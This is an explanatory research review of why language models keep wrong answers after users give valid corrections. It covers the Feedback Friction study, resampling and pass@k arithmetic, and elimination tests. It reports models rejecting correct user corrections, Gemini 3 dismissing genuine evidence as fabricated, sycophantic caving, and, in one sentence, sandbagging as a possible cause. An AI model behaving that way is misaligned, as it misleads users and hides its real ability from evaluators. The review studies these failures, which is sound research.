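# Telling incapacity from obstinacy when language models reject valid corrections

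## What could explain a model that keeps a wrong answer after a valid correction?

When a user points out an error, a large language model may correct itself or repeat the wrong answer. Most research on how models respond to objections has looked at the opposite failure, in which a model drops a right answer because a user disagreed. Lee (2026) points out in *Room to Reconsider* that studies rarely report both this failure and the repair of wrong answers.

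The right remedy depends on why the model keeps its wrong answer. A model that lacks the skill to correct the error needs more training or a tool, while one that has the skill but still keeps its answer needs a different kind of training. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) frames this as the question of whether a model is unable to correct an error or is able to but doesn't.

In a video that spread in September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen" (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The model said three, spelled the word out letter by letter, and said three again. Husk told it the correct answer, four, and the model replied that it was still three. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode uses an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question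 to a stronger model but had not done so here.

Nobody can tell from the video alone why the model kept its answer.

### What a model has to work with

A model's answer draws on its weights and on the conversation. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they hold whatever the model learned about spelling or history. The conversation includes the question, the model's earlier replies, the user's objections, and any documents or search results that someone has added. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use "in-context updating" to mean a change of answer that comes from the conversation. The model's conversation with Husk included its own spelling of "seventeen", which is all a person would need to count its four e's.

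Models write in tokens, which are chunks of text often longer than a single letter (one reason they have trouble counting letters). At each step, the model computes a probability for every candidate token. The software then either takes the most likely token or samples, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "three" 80% and "four" 20%. Taking the most likely token always produces "three", while sampling produces "four" about one time in five. Resampling, or drawing many answers to the same question, can therefore turn up a right answer that a single reply might miss.

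A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. Researchers can measure that probability by asking the model to state its confidence, taking the probability of the words in its answer, or showing the model its own answer and measuring the probability it assigns to the verdict "true". In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) applied all three measures and a probe to the same conversations, and they moved in different directions after the same message. The meaning of a result about "confidence" therefore depends on which measure was used.

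A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each token. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score, such as how likely an answer is to be correct. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

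Developers train a model to predict text, then post-train it on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies to shape how it behaves towards users. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so post-training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it yields to a user's claim more than the evidence warrants. Developers also train models to resist such pressure, and too much of that training might make a model keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

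### What makes a correction valid

A correction is valid if the answer it rejects is wrong. Experimenters usually decide this with an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports many errors in a hand-checked part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that many of these experiments use. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an exchange from MMLU as an example of resistance to feedback. The model Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, a second model with the answer key responds that this is wrong, and Llama repeats its answer. But the key is open to dispute, since histories of that revolution commonly start with Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico, and Llama's answer may have been right.

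A correction can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In another of their examples, a homeowner's insurer would not pay after a fire. The feedback rightly rejected the model's choice of legal theory, but it then treated the insurer's duty to pay as depending on the premiums, which led away from the correct theory.

Corrections also differ in how much information they contain. In a bare objection, the user says only that three is wrong. In an objection with a reason, the user might add that the model has just spelled out four e's. The user can also give evidence the model can inspect, such as a numbered list of the letters, or a stated answer ("it's four"), with or without support. Husk began with a stated answer and later gave the reason.

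Experiments do not always separate pressure from evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define a pressure message as disagreement that supplies no new information, unlike an evidence message such as a reference note. In their tests, though, the pressure message also names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) likewise adds a rival answer to "Are you sure?", and in other tests shows the model all, part, or none of the reasoning behind that answer.

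Evidence can also contain the answer itself. Ma and colleagues illustrate good updating with a model that names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, receives a note about Max Bruch's concerto, and changes its answer to Bruch. The model may have weighed the note, or it may have copied the name. Tran separates what the user does (asks again, agrees, says "wrong") from any answer string in the message, and tests retrieved sentences with and without the answer in them. Jiang and colleagues masked the right answer in their feedback, which ranged from a plain "wrong" to a stronger model's account of the faulty step.

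### When keeping the answer is reasonable

An objection can be true and still give the model little reason to change its answer. Because the model has no access to the answer key, Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model makes it, rather than by whether the new answer is correct. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and some true assertions come without any support.

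Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this means for "seventeen". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model gives "three" 99% and "four" 1%, and that users are four times as likely to say "it's four" when four is right as when three is right. The rule multiplies the odds by that factor of four:

odds on "four" after the objection = 4 × (1 / 99) = 4 / 99, or about 4%

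A model with those numbers should keep its answer. Now suppose that its letter counts are right only 60% of the time and that its confidence matches this record:

odds on "four" after the objection = 4 × (40 / 60) = 160 / 60, or about 73%

The same objection should now change the answer. Nobody knows these quantities in a real conversation, and Shapira and colleagues use the rule only as a standard because models often depart from it. But the arithmetic shows that a refusal can go wrong in the starting probability, in the weight the model gives to the objection, or in the step from the revised probability to the reply.

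A harder case is Google's Gemini 3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried in November 2025, a day before its release. The model would not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles and images, and it dismissed them as fabricated. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Once it had real-time information, it accepted the date and apologised, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

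Some of that resistance was defensible, because anyone can type a false date or paste in a fake article, and the model had no means of checking. Its confidence that the year was still 2024 is harder to defend. People use models for months or years after the training data ends, so a model should expect the current date to be later than its training data suggests. The same defense doesn't apply to Husk's model, which could have checked the objection against the letters it had just spelled out.

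### Three explanations

The explanations differ in what would have to change for the model to say "four".

If the cause is a knowledge gap, the model lacks the fact or skill it needs to reach, recognise or carry out the right answer. That fact or skill would have to come from further training or from a tool, such as a program that counts letters.

The model may not know the answer because it cannot count letters reliably, so "three" is its best guess. Telling it that the answer is "four" would help if it accepted the correction on trust.

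The model may have no way to check the correction, so even though the right answer is already in the conversation, it can't tell whether the user is right. Gemini was in roughly this position without a search tool.

The model may also accept the correction but be unable to carry it out. For example, it may agree that its count of three is wrong, then count again and make the same mistake. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledge a correction with how often they act on it. In coding tasks, they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised their work in 86.4% of cases, which suggests that agreeing to rebuild a program is easier than rebuilding it. In writing tasks, however, models revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction.

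Sometimes a model keeps a wrong answer only because its reply limit is too short. Lee asked several small models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with the same bare objection. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after a follow-up message, and the cave rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B repaired 12% of its wrong answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43%, though its cave rate also rose from 8% to 14%. Someone who saw only the short replies could have thought the model was ignorant or stubborn. Allowing longer replies is a mild form of elicitation, which is prompting or training meant to bring out a model's best performance.

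A model can be much better at one of the skills that a correction calls for than at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to find and fix errors in their own solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but fixed 29%, presumably because it solved some problems afresh and reached a different answer. The recognition figures may overstate how well the models detect errors, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

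If the cause is miscalibrated confidence, the model would have to lower the probability it gives to "three" until it matched how often such counts are right. The same objection would then be enough to change its answer, as in the 60% case above, even if the model learned nothing new about "seventeen".

Yang and Jia (2025) describe a similar case in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* A model answers "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but when asked separately where Clinton was born, it gives an answer that rules her out. Although the weights store the fact that contradicts the first answer, the models they tested withdrew at most about a quarter of such answers when left to continue. A probe trained on unrelated questions tended to score the answers they kept as correct and the ones they withdrew as incorrect. No one objected to the answers in these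 experiments, so they test unprompted correction. Yang and Jia also distinguish the judgement their probe measures from uncertainty, so confidence fits this case only loosely as an explanation.

If the cause is trained stubbornness, the model could recognise that Husk is right, and its confidence in "three" need not be high. Its trained tendency to keep an answer when someone objects would have to change. Such a model might well say "four" if a new user asked it to choose between three and four.

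The model may have a trained habit of holding firm, but this is hard to establish. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that a user suggested 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also adopted suggestions from sources described as credible much less often, including suggestions that would have corrected its answer (27% against 98%). These results look like such a habit, but Shapira and colleagues note that a model which assigns its own answer a higher probability would also change its answer less often, whoever contradicts it, so a comparison between two models cannot distinguish a trained habit from confidence.

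Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on purpose, is a fourth possibility and can imitate any of these.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides resampling, probes and calibration checks, researchers use counterfactual hints. They change one thing in a message, such as replacing a correct suggested answer with a wrong one, and check whether and how the reply changes. They also vary who is said to have made the error, and compare a model before and after a round of training. The entries below are predictions based on the definitions, not findings.

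| Test | Knowledge gap (prediction) | Miscalibrated confidence (prediction) | Trained stubbornness (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling without a correction | Right answer is no more common than guessing would make it; it may be common if only the fix is too hard | Wrong answer dominates the draws | Right answer can be common |
| More room to reason after the correction | Helps if the model has the skill but lacked space; otherwise does little | Helps if reasoning turns up grounds for doubt | Does little; the reasoning defends the first answer |
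| Probe for correctness | Cannot tell right from wrong answers | Scores the wrong answer as correct | Scores the wrong answer as incorrect although the model keeps it |
| Counterfactual hint | Right and wrong suggestions work about equally well | Neither works on high-confidence answers; strong evidence does | Neither works well, even on low-confidence answers |
| Changing who made the error | Model misses the error whoever made it | Model misses the error whoever made it | Model catches the error in someone else's work and keeps it in its own |
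| Calibration check | Confidence may match the record | Confidence far exceeds the record, most of all on answers the model keeps | Refusals occur at every level of confidence |
| Before and after post-training | Refusals stay unless training adds the missing skill | Refusals rise and fall with overconfidence | Refusals rise while knowledge and confidence stay the same |

Some explanations predict nearly the same behavior. A model that assigns 99% probability to "three" will output "four" at most about once in a hundred samples, whether it cannot count or only gives too much weight to a bad count, so resampling alone will not distinguish these two causes.

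A single refusal can also have several causes. Gemini had no data from 2025, gave 2024 too much probability, and may have learned in post-training to treat corrections as tricks. A search tool was enough to change its answer, but that shows only that missing information was one of the causes.

The reason a model keeps a wrong answer can also differ from question to question. A model that miscounts letters may know who wrote a concerto and still refuse to give up a wrong name. Jiang and colleagues found little overlap between the questions on which different models stayed stuck, so the difficulty does not lie in the questions alone. Cases therefore need to be sorted one by one. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) does this for sycophancy, using structural engineering problems. Each model first solves a problem unaided, then sees a correct student solution together with the student's claim that it is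 wrong. Open-weight models rejected the correct work on 34.6% of the problems they had solved. The raw failure rate also includes problems a model could never solve, so it makes weaker models look more sycophantic than they are. A raw count of refused corrections similarly overstates stubbornness, because it includes questions the model could not have answered anyway.

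## How often do models fail to use correct feedback?

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues had a second model explain what was wrong with models' incorrect answers. On most tasks, the models then corrected most of their mistakes, but some wrong answers remained after ten rounds of feedback. They attributed most of these failures to "feedback resistance". Whether that name fits depends on what the feedback left out and how they decided what caused each failure.

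### The Feedback Friction experiment

One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt, until it answers correctly or has used ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before replying.

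They worked on nine tasks:

- AIME 2024 and MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics problems
- TriviaQA and PopQA, which test factual recall
- MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro
- GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in advanced science
- two sets of five-digit multiplications, one in ordinary decimal numbers and one in base 16

The feedback came in three grades. The lowest was a bare objection: "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." For the middle grade, the solver wrote feedback on its own mistake after seeing the correct answer and, if there was one, a worked solution. For the highest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback from the same information.

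A filter then replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback, whether as a number, a name or an option letter. In decimal multiplication, it also removed the partial products, since the solver could get the answer just by adding them.

The experiment gave no further feedback on a question once the model had answered it correctly, so accuracy could not fall. It therefore measures how many wrong answers the model corrected, but cannot show how many right answers the same feedback would have overturned.

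Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. After ten rounds of the best feedback, even the strongest solvers were 15 to 25 percentage points below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy on AIME, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems.

The quality of the feedback made a large difference. With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than with bare objections, and at 96.5% on GPQA, a gain of 10.6 points. Scout gained more, 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA. These gains show that neither model ignored criticism altogether.

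The paper does not give repair rates, but we can calculate them from its charts for Llama 3.3. Even with feedback, the model left 20% of its wrong answers uncorrected on GPQA, 26% on TriviaQA, 27% on MMLU Pro and 28% in decimal multiplication.

### How the target accuracy works

The target accuracy is supposed to be the score of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues refer readers to their analysis of errors for the calculation, but that analysis contains no formula. The most natural reading is that they count a problem as attainable unless something other than the solver was to blame, such as mistaken feedback:

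target accuracy = final accuracy + share of all problems left unsolved because of "feedback resistance"

If a solver ends at 90% and resistance accounts for seven in ten of the problems it did not solve, the target would be 97%. If this reading is right, the 7-point shortfall counts the same labels in another way, so it is not independent evidence of resistance.

Those labels came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It read the full record of each problem that Claude 3.7 failed to solve and chose a cause for the failure.

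| Task | Solver | Feedback resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
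| AIME 2024 | Both versions | 100% | 0% | 0% |

To check the labels, two people independently classified 50 randomly chosen errors from each task. o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini agreed 78% of the time. Some of the percentages are based on very few problems. For instance, 85.7% and 14.3% match six out of seven and one out of seven.

### Does "resistance" mean that the solver refused?

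The 96% agreement suggests that people and o4-mini applied the categories in the same way, but it does not show that the solvers refused feedback. The labelling prompt defines "Model is Not Following Feedback" as failing to incorporate the feedback properly, which covers both a solver that ignores a criticism and one that accepts it but can't make the correction.

The prompt also gave o4-mini two options closer to a knowledge gap, one for problems beyond the solver's knowledge and one for problems that needed a tool such as a calculator. The published table has no column for either, and the paper does not explain why. A labeller that sees only the transcript also has little basis for judging what a solver can do.

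Hiding the answer makes this problem worse because the solver can't just repeat a number from the feedback, as it could if told "it's four". It has to understand the criticism and then finish the calculation correctly.

The base-16 multiplication task shows how much this matters. Base 16 uses the digits 0 to 9 and then A to F. One of the problems is 69837 × 17635, with both numbers in base 16. The worked solution multiplies 69837 by each digit of 17635, starting with 69837 × 5 = 20F913, shifts each result into place and adds it to the running total. The filter hid only the final sum, so feedback could contain all the partial products and leave the solver little to do except add them.

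No solver got above 20% on base-16 multiplication after ten rounds, which Jiang and colleagues describe as "severe limitations in feedback integration". But in decimal multiplication, where the filter removed more of the working, both Claude models ended up close to 100%. A trained habit of holding firm should have lowered their scores there too. The solvers more likely lacked the knowledge to calculate reliably in base 16.

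The paper acknowledges that the feedback was also less reliable in base 16, but the solvers missed even the lower target that allows for this. The paper's worked decimal example also contains an error, giving 19365 × 12534 as 242,579,910 instead of 242,720,910.

A geometry problem shows the same difficulty in words. The solver must find the probability that a random point inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is cut into quarters, each quarter has the centre at one corner and a corner of the original rectangle diagonally opposite, so by symmetry half of its points are closer to the centre. Scout answered 1/4 because it took the region near the centre to be a rectangle with sides half as long. It then received correct feedback that slanting lines bound the region. Scout replied that its understanding had changed and described the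 slanting lines accurately, but then derived 1/4 again, this time from a square.

When Jiang and colleagues asked solver models whether they understood the feedback, they answered yes more than 95% of the time. A model can answer yes without understanding, so this is weak evidence of comprehension, but it does show that the models rarely rejected the feedback openly.

A better measure would separate whether a model adopts a correction from whether it can reason from it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) does this with grid-based logic puzzles. As conversations grew longer, models adopted fewer corrections and became worse at working out what a correction implied for other cells. By the end, they made fewer than a tenth of the further repairs possible. They also sometimes adopted a correction and later overwrote it while reworking the puzzle. Under the labels in *Feedback Friction*, all of these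 failures could count as resistance.

The strongest evidence that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures comes from the multiple-choice tasks. A solver that knew no science could answer any four-option GPQA question within four attempts by eliminating each rejected option. Yet Maverick's final accuracy with bare objections was about 86%. Jiang and colleagues noticed that solvers often kept choosing one or two options even after the feedback had ruled them out.

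Overconfidence or a trained habit might explain that, but ignorance of science does not. A simpler possible explanation is that models tend to copy text already in their prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents, which act by writing calls to software tools. After a call failed, the models wrote exactly the same call again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failed call was in the transcript. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call, whatever the error message said. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* also had all their wrong answers in the prompt, so copying may explain some of their repetitions too.

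### What helped, and what did not explain the failures

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on Scout and Maverick. The first was to start the temperature at zero and raise it by 0.15 each round, which makes sampling more random. The solvers gave more varied answers but seldom reached the right one, and accuracy barely improved.

The second remedy added a filter. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, and the software discarded any the solver had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. If none were new, it picked one of the original 25. This worked better on both multiple-choice and open questions, though every task still ended below its target. On a four-option question, a new answer must be right once three options have been rejected, so the question can stay unsolved for ten rounds only if, in most of them, all 25 answers repeat a rejected option or contain no readable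 choice.

They then looked for properties of the questions, or of the first answers, that would predict which errors survived.

An early version of the paper reported no link between the solver's confidence in its first reply and how much it would improve. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in that reply. But most tokens in a long solution have little to do with whether its answer is right, and on GPQA the scores ranged only from about 0.91 to 0.99.

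The published version by Jiang and colleagues reverses the conclusion. It uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question many times. Accuracy hardly improved on questions where the answers agreed, but rose by roughly 40 to 80 percentage points where they varied most. This may be partly because consistent answers are more often right to begin with, which leaves less to improve. Even so, the study is no longer evidence against miscalibrated confidence as a cause.

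For PopQA, Wikipedia page views provided an estimate of how often a person or thing appeared in Llama 3.3's training data. Popularity had no consistent relation to improvement.

They also had Llama 3.3 answer questions from four tasks 100 times each and grouped the questions by how often it was right. They saw no consistent pattern here either, but in their charts, 216 of the 264 questions that remained unsolved after feedback were ones the model had answered correctly in no more than about a tenth of its unaided attempts. That fits a knowledge gap, though a model that is confidently wrong would produce the same result. Feedback still repaired 71% of the wrong answers in this group, compared with 80% in the others.

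Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication, where it began at 0.9%, than on five-digit multiplication, where it began at 2.2%. If the number of steps were the main obstacle, it should have improved less on the longer problems.

**Overlap between models.** The three Llama models' failures overlapped more on some tasks than others. All three missed 36% of the AIME problems that at least one of them left unsolved. The figure was 7% for GPQA and 0.7% for decimal multiplication. Low overlap doesn't rule out knowledge gaps, because models trained differently can lack different skills.

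### Newer models and feedback from users

The solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No comparable measurements appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026. The closest results come from models released in the second half of 2025.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions that models made with and without feedback. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming and mathematics, and OpenAI o3's answers to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error of a different kind, for 2,000 in total. It might swap a cause with its effect, replace a name or number, reverse a condition, or leave out something essential, such as the clause that limits a database command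 to inactive accounts. It also wrote short, casual feedback like a user might type.

Gemini 3 Flash itself and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, revised the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the planted error was gone. The two middle columns come from a smaller sample.

| Model | No feedback | Told only that it is wrong | Told what the problem is | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
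| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

(For Qwen3-8B, the text of the paper gives slightly different figures from its tables: 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.)

The larger model found most of the errors unaided and left only 4.4% uncorrected when given the fix, while the smaller one still left about a fifth. The prompt told both models to revise an answer that another model had written, which left little room for obstinacy. Qwen's failures are therefore more likely to reflect limited skill than a tendency to stick to its own answer.

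Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the issues without the feedback and 89% with it, and Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. These figures are much less certain than those for the planted errors, because the judge agreed less with human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real conversations. Real users also often complain without explaining what a good answer would be, so the judge may have had no firm basis for a verdict.

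The no-feedback column matters because a model may fix an error simply by trying again. *Feedback Friction* has no such comparison. Other studies suggest that retrying accounts for a good part of the improvement that seems to come from feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) attributes 47.7% of wrong-to-right changes to the feedback itself. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of puzzles when given suggestions about its mistakes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18% whether it was given suggestions or only invited to continue. For very small coding models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found no form of feedback that beat fresh attempts of the same total length.

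Studies that score replies by asking a model which of two answers it prefers will also underestimate how often models use feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, in which the answer written with feedback had removed an error and the one written without it had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations, often because the other answer was better written.

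Gemini 3 Flash also compared pairs of Qwen's answers in which only one answer had the error removed. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model that cannot find a correction unaided is thus also somewhat worse at recognising one, and users are most likely to correct it on those questions.

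## Can the model reach the right answer if it tries again or reasons longer?

A model that keeps giving three as the number of e's in "seventeen" after being corrected may still be able to produce the right answer, four. The simplest test is to sample several new answers to the original question without the correction in the prompt. If "four" appears far more often than chance, the model can reach the answer, and a knowledge gap no longer fully explains why it rejected the correction.

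### How resampling works

The experimenter asks the question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and records each answer. If the model could see its earlier replies, the prompt would be different, which would change the probabilities of its answers.

The temperature has to be above zero, or a hundred new conversations will all produce practically the same reply. *Feedback That Backfires* encountered this problem. When the software deleted a failed call and let the model try again from the old prompt, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common.

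Higher temperatures give more varied answers but also more bad ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early Codex programming models. For one of them, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt at each problem and 0.8 with a hundred. A test of whether a model can reach an answer at all should therefore use a fairly high temperature, although the share of right answers will differ from what users see at the usual setting.

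Grading must also be accurate, because a few mistakes matter when only two answers in a hundred are right. The Codex experiments graded each program by running it against a set of tests. For multiple-choice questions, Lee found in trial runs that software searching a reply for a letter often picked up an option the model had only mentioned while reasoning.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a model answers a question n = 100 times and is right c = 2 times. The usual measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k answers would be right:

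pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k come from the wrong ones. For k = 10:

pass@10 = 1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.19

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.18 here, and on average it comes out too low.

The calculation has to be done separately for each question. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) describes a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. Given the 33.2% figure, the simpler formula predicts 86.7% within five attempts. The prediction is too high because the formula treats all tasks as equally hard, while an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

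The same problem affects the *Feedback Friction* questions that Llama 3.3 got right in at most about a tenth of its unaided attempts. A question with ten right answers in a hundred has a pass@10 of 67%, while one with none has a pass@10 of zero. The group therefore includes both questions the model could probably solve with a few more tries and questions it may never solve.

Even zero right answers leave some doubt. If the true chance of a right answer is p, the chance of missing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

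(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 misses and no correct answers, the model might still be right up to about 3% of the time. It takes about 3,000 such misses to show that the success rate is below one in a thousand. One Codex problem had a pass rate of 0.5% per attempt, so 100 samples would all fail 61% of the time.

A model that can produce a right answer may be unable to pick it out from its other attempts. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of them. But when the researchers chose the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, it passed for only 44.5%. A user who points out wrong answers could help such a model a good deal, if the model then gives another of its answers.

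### Why retrying in the same conversation is different

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula assumes independent answers to the same prompt. That assumption fails when the model answers again after a user objects, because the wrong answer is now part of the prompt.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*. When the prompt showed the model's wrong answer and a message that it was incorrect, the model repeated that answer 60.9% of the time. The same wrong answers came up only 16.6% of the time in fresh conversations, so the model's usual tendency to give those answers does not fully explain the repeats.

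They also kept the message but removed the old answer from the prompt. On the questions common to both versions, repeats fell from 51.6% to 12.4%, and right answers rose from 30.9% to 53.0%. The model was able to solve many of these problems but did worse when it could see its earlier attempt. It still responded to being told that the attempt was incorrect. With the old answer shown, it repeated itself less often and was right more often when told this than when asked only for a review.

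This comparison can't separate copying from a trained habit of defending answers, since removing the answer leaves nothing to copy or defend. Seeing an old attempt can also help. On short Python tasks, another small model, Olmo-3-7B, passed the visible tests 68.5% of the time when it could see its failed program and 59.1% when it could see only the error report, presumably because a nearly correct program is worth editing.

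*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that models that repeat an error are doing something closer to copying than to defending their own answer. Models were shown a wrong solution and asked to check it before solving the problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was correct on 51.9% of its attempts at ten hard AIME 2024 problems without a draft, and on 17.5% after reading a wrong draft written by another model. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B itself had judged the draft incorrect, it solved only 28.5%. On an arithmetic puzzle, models' solutions were also more similar in structure to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not.

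Stronger models lost much less accuracy when given a draft. On the same AIME problems, GPT-5 scored 88.8% without a draft and 88.1% with one, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8% either way. However, GPT-5 lost about six points on two of three other sets of contest problems.

A model may also repeat an answer because it gives that answer most of the probability. If it gives "three" 80% and "four" 20%, two independent replies will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning that rewards only a right first answer concentrates the probabilities in this way. They trained a small Qwen model with this method, and on about 70% of the questions it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. Training may simply have put too much probability on one answer,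 so this repetition need not be trained stubbornness as defined here, even though training produced it. When they instead trained the model with a "try again" message after each wrong answer, its success over several turns rose by up to 14%.

A repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives the same answer in fresh conversations. If the two rates are similar, the model's usual probability of giving that answer is enough to explain the repetition. If the model repeats the answer much more often after an objection, as Qwen3-8B did, something in the conversation is making that answer more likely.

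### The elimination test

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test, because a model can eliminate rejected options without knowing the subject. If a question has four options and the user truthfully rejects every wrong choice, a model that is still wrong on its fourth attempt must have repeated a rejected option.

We can calculate how often someone who knows nothing about the subject would remain wrong:

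| Way of answering | Still wrong after 4 attempts | Still wrong after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options every time | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| Avoids only the option just rejected | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| Avoids every rejected option | 0% | 0% |

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick left about 14% of GPQA questions unsolved after ten bare objections, which is worse than the 5.6% that blind guessing would leave.

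A model can fail the elimination test for several reasons besides trained stubbornness. Some systems drop older messages to save space, so the model may have lost the context. It may have misread the objection as a complaint about its reasoning or format, corrected that, and arrived at the same letter. It may treat the user as unreliable, which is justified if the answer key is wrong. It may also copy the rejected letter because that letter appears several times in the prompt.

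An experimenter can rule out some of these explanations by asking the model, just before its fourth answer, which options the user has not yet rejected. If it names the one remaining option and then picks another, it has neither lost the context nor misread the objections. Asking it to assume that the rejections are correct would then test for distrust.

Passing the elimination test doesn't show that the model understands the subject either, because a model that reaches the last option by crossing out the others may not know why that option is right.

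### How much improvement comes from retrying?

For open questions, which have no short list of options to eliminate, experimenters can compare how much a model improves after feedback with how much it improves by retrying alone. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with thirteen open-weight models of 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model was a student of every model, including itself, which made 169 student-teacher pairs.

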